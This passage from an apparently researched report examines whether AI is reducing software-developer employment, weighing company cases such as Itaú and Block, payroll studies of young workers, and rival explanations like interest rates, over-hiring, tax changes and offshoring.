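- The engineer had spent four years on the bank's systems. Vilas Boas and colleagues think a less experienced person would have got different results.
- The platform had to work with the bank's old systems, but much of the code was new. The first three weeks went largely on creating repositories and infrastructure.
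- Other people still tested the software, and an accessibility specialist signed off each feature. The time from starting a piece of work to delivering it stayed at 15 to 20 days, even as the engineer produced more.
- If the engineer had left, nobody else would have understood the whole product.

Because of the last problem, Vilas Boas and colleagues recommend two engineers who check each other's work, plus part of a product strategist's time, though they have not tested this arrangement. If the strategist spent a quarter of their time on the team, it would have 2.25 people instead of four, a cut of 44%. The researchers attribute much of the speed to fewer handovers between specialists, a gain that studies of individual developers cannot detect. They do not report what the other three people did instead, and they think larger teams remain valuable for uncertain products and for software that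 must be maintained for years.

### Block

Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, announced on 26 February 2026 that it was laying off more than 4,000 of its more than 10,000 employees. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told shareholders that AI tools had changed how to build and run a company (Kurtenbach, 2026). Block's share price rose more than 20% before trading began the next day.

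The main rival explanation is that Block had hired too many people. It had about 3,835 employees in 2019 and about 13,000 at its peak in 2023, according to Parameter. After the cut to just under 6,000, it still had about 50% more employees than before the pandemic. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey's Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) notes that the company had been restructuring since 2024 while its shares lagged. Less than three weeks before the announcement, *Dorsey's Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026) reported that managers were warning hundreds of people about their jobs during annual reviews.

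Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, told Fortune (2026) that the cut was not about bloat. Gross profit per employee had risen from about $750,000 in 2024 to $1 million in 2025, and the company's targets implied about $2 million in 2026. But if gross profit stayed the same, removing 40% of the staff would raise that ratio to about $1.67 million. Gross profit would then have to grow by about 20% to reach $2 million per employee, which a company can achieve without AI.

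Block's performance after the cuts is the best evidence that the AI explanation was more than an excuse. *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* (Adams, 2026) reports that Dorsey said in August that Block was developing and releasing products faster with about half the staff. Third-quarter gross profit was $3.2 billion, up 22% from a year earlier. If Block had fired people it needed, it would probably have run into visible trouble within seven months.

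However, an overstaffed company would also have coped with the cut. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes nearly all of the growth in operating income to Cash App's lending business, where new consumer loans rose by 40%. Lending can grow quickly without more software. Product development spending fell by 11%, according to 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Headcount fell much more. The cuts may have fallen mostly on people outside product development, or the company may now spend more on AI and on pay for the engineers who stayed. Dorsey's word is not enough to show whether Block coped because of AI or because it had been overstaffed. Block would have to publish what its engineers shipped before and after the cut.

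### Is AI a pretext?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, argue that AI was not the real reason for any of the software layoffs they examined. On Block, they cite the earlier hiring and a Cash App data scientist who turned down a 75% retention raise and quit, saying that she had seen very limited productivity gains from AI. They also describe two other companies:

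| Company | Cut | Stated reason | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snap, April 2026 | About 1,000 jobs | Mainly AI, which wrote 65% of new code | An activist investor was demanding savings, and Snap had lost money every year since it went public in 2017 |
| Intuit, May 2026 | About 3,000 jobs | Too many managers and coordinating roles, nothing to do with AI | The press linked the cut to new deals with Anthropic and OpenAI |

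Snap was under so much pressure that it would probably have cut jobs even without AI. Narayanan and Kapoor add that 150 of the jobs were in the augmented-reality division, which they would not expect if AI were replacing programmers. But about 850 were in other divisions, and AI may have influenced which jobs Snap thought it could do without.

Intuit differs from the other cases because its chief executive said AI was not the reason for the job cuts. It is reasonable to believe him, but Itaú's experience suggests that AI use and the need for coordinating roles are somewhat related. If agents let one engineer do work that used to pass between several specialists, a firm needs fewer people to manage the handovers.

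Survey evidence also suggests that companies exaggerate AI's role in job cuts. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a poll in which 59% of American hiring managers said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because this explanation was better received than financial trouble. In another survey of more than 1,000 executives around the world, only 2% said they had made large cuts because of AI they were already using, while 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI and another 39% had made smaller ones.

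These numbers could mean that firms use AI as an excuse for job cuts, as the hiring managers' answers describe, or that executives cut staff because they expect AI to do the work soon. In the second case, workers lose their jobs because of AI even if the software is not ready. If the executives are wrong, their firms will have to hire again or accept less output, so these cuts are better evidence of executives' expectations than of productivity.

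Companies that report mass layoffs to New York State almost never cite AI as a cause. Since March 2025, the state's form has included a box to tick if AI or automation was a cause. More than 160 companies filed in the first year and none ticked it. By late May 2026 one had, the coffee company Nespresso, for 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers. The true share is probably higher than 0.2%, because companies have reasons to understate AI's role on a government form, just as they have reasons to overstate it to shareholders. But it would have to be many times higher for AI to explain most layoffs in the state. The filings cover all industries, not only software.

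Narayanan and Kapoor make a broader version of the bottleneck argument: deciding what to build and delivering it still take engineers. The steady delivery times at Itaú fit this, but agents there also drafted requirements and specifications, so they can do some of the work of deciding what to build. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that layoffs are a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs, because firms seem to respond mostly by hiring more slowly. AI could therefore be a pretext for the job cuts announced in 2026 and still reduce employers' need for new developers. Only payroll and hiring data can test whether it does.

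### The companies that build the models

Any effect of AI on staffing should appear first at AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, because AI already writes most of their code. Their headcounts would still be hard to interpret, because a company that wants three times as much software and research as a year ago needs 50% more engineers even if AI doubles each engineer's output.

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic comes closer to measuring the gain itself. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and it thinks most of the speedup came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached the estimate.

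The assessment measures the pace of research progress, which also depends on computing power and the number of people working on the problem. METR's estimate does not include how many engineers Anthropic would need to keep its earlier pace. A lab racing its competitors has a strong reason to use AI to go faster with the same number of people or more. A bank with a fixed list of regulatory changes to make has less reason to go faster, so it could gain less speed from AI and still cut more jobs.

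## Payroll and job-posting data on developers

In the United States, payroll records and official statistics show more software developers than ever before, but far fewer in their early twenties than in 2022.

### Record employment, slower growth

Bessen puts the number of US software developers at a record 2.5 million in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' official profile of the occupation, *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, gives only 1,717,800 for 2025. Bessen's figure probably comes from the government's monthly household survey, in which people describe their own jobs, while the official count relies mostly on employers' reports. The employer count also grew, by 10% between May 2022 and May 2025, according to *AI has torched the market for junior programmers*, a blog post that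 compiles official and payroll figures.

Employment growth has slowed, though. In *AI and Coder Employment*, Crane and Soto (2026) followed ten occupations in which programming is an important skill, including software developers and database administrators. These "coders" made up 3.7% of US employment in 2022. Their number grew nearly 5% a year before ChatGPT's release and about 1% a year afterwards. In industries where more than a tenth of the staff are coders, growth fell from 6% a year to roughly zero.

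To check whether those industries had simply had a bad few years, Crane and Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve, calculated how many coders there would be if every industry had kept the same share of coders in its workforce. For example, if an industry with 300 coders grows by 5%, it should end up with 315. If it has only 303, the shortfall of 12 is specific to coders. By this measure, coder employment has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT's release, which adds up to roughly half a million missing jobs over three years. The method can't identify the cause, because anything that affects coders more than their colleagues would have the same effect.

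### Did cheaper software create the jobs?

Bessen argues that developers' jobs have grown because AI makes software cheaper and better, so people want more of it. His figures show that demand grew faster than productivity, but not that cheaper software caused the extra demand, since demand had already been growing for decades.

If demand for software is elastic, faster productivity growth should speed up hiring. Output per developer grew about 2 points a year faster after 2022 than before. With an elasticity of demand of 1.5, the headcount formula implies that this should have added about 1 point a year to employment growth. Instead, employment growth for the coders in Crane and Soto's data slowed by 3 to 4 points. This doesn't refute Bessen, because high interest rates or earlier over-hiring could have offset a boost from cheaper software. Still, a record number of developers is weak evidence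 that demand is elastic.

AI's effect on developer jobs also depends on how quickly it raises productivity. Bessen notes that output per developer rose by 150% between 2003 and 2025 while jobs kept growing, and doubts that "a mere 50 percent" improvement from AI would be different. Crane and Soto expect cheaper coding to create more jobs in the long run than in the short run, because businesses need time to adapt and develop new products. At the earlier pace, a 50% improvement took about ten years. If AI delivers the same improvement in two or three years, employment could fall for a while even if Bessen is right about the long run.

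### The payroll study

The main evidence on young workers comes from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ over 26 million people in the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows a fixed set of these client firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in the sample each month. The study first appeared in August 2025, and the figures here are from the August 2026 revision.

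The researchers measured AI exposure using GPT-4's ratings of how much language models could help with each occupation's tasks, then sorted the occupations into five groups. The most exposed group includes software developers, accountants and customer service representatives, and the least exposed includes cleaners, plumbers and construction labourers. The ratings predate coding agents, and Crane and Soto found that the ratings and data on actual Claude use agree on only half of the most exposed jobs. But both measures put at least 98% of coders in the top fifth, so the disagreement hardly affects how developers are classified.

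Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while it grew by about 10% in the other three groups. By June 2026, employment in the exposed groups was about 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the others.

The 19% is therefore a gap between two trends, and almost half of it comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. It also covers many occupations besides software. Older workers had no comparable gap, and employment among 35-to-49-year-olds in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Employment across the whole sample rose by 6%, so there is no sign of mass job losses.

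### Fewer hires, not more departures

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms were hiring fewer young workers in exposed jobs, while those already employed were not leaving more often than before. Because workers age out of a four-year band quickly, a cut in hiring soon reduces employment within it. Suppose a firm has 40 developers aged 22 to 25, and each year ten turn 26 and the firm hires ten 22-year-olds. If it starts hiring seven a year instead, the group shrinks to 28 after four years, a fall of 30%, although nobody has lost a job.

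The drop in recruitment should eventually reduce the number of slightly older workers too, and this may have begun. Employment of 26-to-30-year-olds grew 5–7% less in the most exposed fifth of jobs than in the least exposed fifth, though the lower estimate is not statistically significant.

Base pay has changed much less than employment. After ChatGPT's release, pay grew somewhat faster for the youngest developers than for older ones, although this difference shrank towards the end of the data. One possible reason for the faster growth is that firms mostly stopped hiring lower-paid engineers, which increases average pay even if no individual's pay rises. The data leave out bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of a developer's pay.

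### Why the headline figure changed

Earlier versions of the study led with a gap of 13%, using data up to July 2025, and then 16%, using data up to September. Those figures came from a statistical model that compared groups of workers within the same firm, so it did not count a firm shrinking across the board as an effect of AI exposure. The researchers now lead with the simple comparison because it requires no modelling choices. By that measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025, so it has since widened by 4 points, rather than the 6 points found by comparing the headline figures.

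The model's within-firm estimates have also become less reliable. Job titles are missing for about 30% of workers, and for the revision the researchers filled in many of them from the same person's other records. They also improved how they match ADP's job codes to the exposure ratings. These corrections barely changed the simple trends, but the within-firm estimates were sensitive to them. Those estimates still point to a decline, with varying precision. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) acknowledges that this raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused. The within-firm comparison was the researchers' best protection against the possibility that young people in exposed jobs happened to work for struggling firms.

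Adjusting for education weakens the result more than any other adjustment tested. The youngest workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but the gap is 9 points after adjusting for the share of workers with degrees. The adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, since language models are good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. Or graduates may be struggling for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. In occupations where over 70% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell overall, and it fell almost as much in the less exposed jobs as in the more exposed ones. Some of young developers' difficulties are therefore probably common to young graduates in general. Unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years,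 according to *What is really happening to jobs?*, a research review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research.

The sample is not typical of the whole economy either. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP data but 2 points in a large Census Bureau survey. This matters less for developers because the two sources nearly agree in professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. About half of US developers work for software publishers, computer services firms or the finance industry, according to official figures.

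### Developers on their own

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates the payroll figures every month on a public dashboard. The October 2026 update reports large declines since November 2022 for software developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines for the next-youngest group, and growth for everyone older. The lab's summary gives no percentages. The most recent percentages are in *AI has torched the market for junior programmers* and were read off a chart in the study's November 2025 version. Employment of developers aged 22 to 25 was down 19% from its peak in late 2022, and employment of those aged 41 to 49 was up 14%.

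This 19% is an actual fall in one occupation, in data that end about nine months before the headline figure's data, so the match between the two figures is a coincidence. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also gives a fall of nearly 20% for the youngest developers but measures it from 2024, probably misdating the same decline.

Young developers are a small part of the profession, so a large fall in their number is compatible with Bessen's record. The blog post estimates that they make up about 8% of developers and that total employment rose by 4.4%. For every 100 developers in late 2022, this means:

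| Age | Late 2022 | Autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Older | 92 | 97.9 |
| All | 100 | 104.4 |

Older developers' employment had to grow by only 6.4% over three years to more than make up for the loss.

Employment totals also hide differences between job titles. The same post reports that the number of "computer programmers", the official category for people who write code to someone else's specification, fell by 16% between May 2024 and May 2025. The government had projected a 6% fall over a decade. The number of web developers fell by 11% and software testers by 6.5%, while the number of software developers grew by 2% and data scientists by 12%. Some people may just have new titles, but the pattern is what one would expect if firms needed fewer people for routine coding.

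### Job postings

Job postings for developers have started to recover. According to the blog post, postings on Indeed reached a low in May 2025, then rose for thirteen months in a row, and by June 2026 were 10% higher than a year before. SIEPR, citing a July 2026 Indeed report, says developer postings grew faster than those for other occupations over the previous year.

This is good news mainly for experienced developers so far. Entry-level software postings were still 28% below their 2022 peak. Postings also don't always lead to hires, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research in which AI help led employers to advertise more jobs that they were less likely to fill. The dashboard's description covers the whole period since 2022, so it might not show a small recent improvement for the youngest developers.

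### Firms that use AI and firms that don't

The payroll study compares occupations rather than firms because ADP removes the firms' names from the data. If AI is reducing junior hiring, the firms that use it most should be hiring the fewest juniors, but studies have found conflicting results on whether they are.

Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger used US résumés and job postings to compare firms that adopted generative AI with firms that did not. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), they found that junior employment fell sharply at the adopters while senior employment hardly changed. The fall was concentrated in the occupations most exposed to AI, and adopters' postings for junior jobs increasingly left out the tasks that AI can do.

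In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI, including software development, and linked their answers to government employment records. SIEPR reports that they found changes in workers' tasks and use of time, but none in employment, hours or earnings. The Danish data are precise enough to rule out average effects above about 1%, according to the blog post. In the 2026 version of their study, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same divergence between young and older workers as in the American data. However, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged its staff to use AI.

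The Danish result is the best evidence against AI as the main cause, because the same age pattern appeared there regardless of employers' attitudes to AI. But employees often use chatbots without encouragement, and a firm that expects AI to do junior work soon may stop hiring before adopting it. The averages also combine all eleven occupations, so they could hide a fall in the hiring of young programmers.

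The American study has the opposite weakness, since firms that adopt AI early may differ from others in ways that also affect whom they hire. Another study cited by SIEPR found that employment at firms that bought AI tools grew by 10% over the next two years, mostly at the heaviest spenders. Growing firms probably buy more software of every kind, so this result doesn't show that AI creates jobs. Chen and Stratton's estimates are compatible with all three studies, because they rule out sudden large cuts in engineering staff but not slower hiring.

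### Interest rates

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. This hurts firms that depend on investors' money, as many software companies do. If higher rates caused the fall in junior jobs, hiring should have started to drop in spring 2022 and recovered as rates came down, and the jobs most sensitive to interest rates should have declined most.

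The start of the decline fits an interest-rate explanation well. SIEPR cites two studies in which hiring in AI-exposed occupations began to fall after the Federal Reserve changed policy but before ChatGPT's release, and Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed interest rates for the payroll study's findings. The later years fit badly, because the gap kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall. Jobs sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, also tend to have low AI exposure. Adjusting for this sensitivity reduces the gap for the most exposed fifth only from 17.9 points to 17.8. However, the sensitivity measure uses pre-2020 data and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect on software start-ups.

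*Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) concludes that interest rates are not a good explanation for the unusually large fall in entry-level hiring. But according to the dashboard's notes on these results, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024 with the broadest set of controls, and other causes probably explain the earlier part. Interest rates are therefore a reasonable explanation for the drop in 2022 and 2023, but a poor one for the drop since.

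Fortune also cites Torsten Slok of Apollo Global Management, who blames a job market in which firms neither hire nor fire much. Such a market hurts newcomers most because they need to be hired, and graduates enter exposed jobs later than other people enter less exposed ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that they found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among 18-to-21-year-olds. A general hiring freeze is therefore less likely to explain the whole decline among developers, though it could still explain part of it.

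### Over-hiring in the pandemic

Technology companies hired heavily in 2021 and 2022. If they were only correcting for that hiring, employment should have fallen back to its earlier level and then stopped falling.

Employment of young workers in all exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–2019 and mid-2020. It had lost all of that gain by November 2022, and then kept falling by about another 17 points. Leaving out computer occupations hardly changes the gap (19.0 points instead of 19.3), and leaving out technology firms reduces it to 16.6.

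These tests show that a technology slump did not cause the economy-wide gap. They provide much less evidence about developers, because they exclude developers from the data. Crane and Soto's figures are more compatible with over-hiring. Coder employment in early 2026 was still fairly close to its 2016–2019 trend, so some of the slowdown may be a return to normal after a boom. The slowdown was also sharpest in the industries with the most coders. A firm with too many developers may keep the ones it has and stop hiring, which would produce the same age pattern as AI.

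Over-hiring probably contributed to the fall in junior developer jobs, though no available data show by how much. However, young customer service representatives had a similar decline in employment, and their older colleagues a similar increase, without a comparable hiring boom. One cause that affects both occupations is a simpler explanation than two separate ones.

### The tax on software spending

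From 2022, Section 174 of the US tax code required firms to spread the deduction for research costs, including software development, over five years, or fifteen for work done abroad. Previously, they could deduct the full cost in the year they paid it. Under the new rule, a start-up that spent its entire $1 million in revenue on American developers could deduct only a tenth of that spending in the first year. At a tax rate of 21%, it would owe $189,000 despite having made no profit. In July 2025, Congress restored the immediate deduction for work done in the United States.

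The rule should have discouraged firms from hiring developers of any age, especially firms without much cash, and hiring should have begun to recover in the second half of 2025. The rise in job postings roughly fits this timing, although it began two months before the law passed. But the rule can't explain why employment of older developers kept growing while it was in force, or the similar decline among young customer service workers.

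Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue against the tax explanation by citing their results without technology firms and computer occupations, but those results again leave out the workers the tax change would affect. Crane and Soto treat tax changes as shocks to whole industries, but this one raised the cost of developers relative to, say, salespeople, so it could also appear in their estimates as a shock specific to coders. The tax change may have slowed the growth of developer employment overall, but it is unlikely to be the main reason young developers did so much worse than older ones.

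### Offshoring and remote work

If firms have moved junior work to cheaper countries, American jobs should have declined most in occupations that people can do from anywhere. Lambert and Schindler found something close to this in professional networking profiles and job postings. The share of juniors among new hires fell in AI-exposed jobs, but remote work accounted for the pattern. This need not mean the work moved abroad, because beginners are also harder to train remotely.

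Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated this analysis as closely as they could with ADP's records and found that AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring. They suggest that the results differ because of the data, or because they used age where Lambert and Schindler used a rating of each job's seniority. They also found a gap in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, where neither remote work nor offshoring is a likely cause.

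Comparing occupations can't show whether AI or offshoring reduced the hiring of junior developers, because developers' work is both highly exposed to AI and easy to do remotely. A better test of offshoring would be whether companies that hired fewer junior developers at home hired more in countries such as India, but US payroll data can't show that. US tax rules did make offshoring less attractive, because firms had to spread deductions for foreign work over three times as many years as those for domestic work.

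### A decline that began too early

In 2022, ChatGPT could not do a junior developer's job, and coding agents became common only in 2025. If AI caused the decline, the decline should have started small and sped up as the tools improved.

The developer figures partly match this. According to the blog post, the number of young developers peaked a couple of months before ChatGPT's release, then fell slowly through 2023 and fastest in 2024 and early 2025. The post attributes the acceleration to agents, but much of it came before agents were widely used.

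The wider payroll data show no acceleration since then. The gap for young workers in exposed jobs reached 15% in the 32 months up to July 2025, or nearly half a point a month. It grew by another 4 points in the next 11 months, or a little over a third of a point a month, while AI's share of new code more than doubled. These data are a weak test for developers because most exposed jobs don't involve coding, but they are still hard to reconcile with the idea that better agents are rapidly replacing junior staff.

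Expectations about AI could partly explain why the decline began early. A manager who thinks AI will soon do routine work has a reason not to hire a trainee who needs two years to become useful. The timing suggests that other causes started the decline and that AI, or the expectation of it, has probably prolonged it.

### Official forecasts

The US government still expects the number of software developers to grow, but more slowly than it did before. In August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected a rise of 10%, or 174,700, between 2025 and 2035, compared with 3.5% for all occupations (*Employment Projections*, 2026). Its previous projection, which it was still publishing in July, was 15.8% between 2024 and 2034 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). The old figures imply about 1.96 million developers in 2034, and the new ones about 1.89 million in 2035.

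For young people, the number of openings matters more than growth. The government expects about 106,100 openings a year for developers and software testers together, but growth accounts for only about 18,500 of them. The rest come from people who retire or change occupation, so the forecast depends heavily on whether firms replace them. If employers left one in five of those vacancies unfilled, the loss of about 17,500 jobs a year would cancel nearly all of the projected growth.
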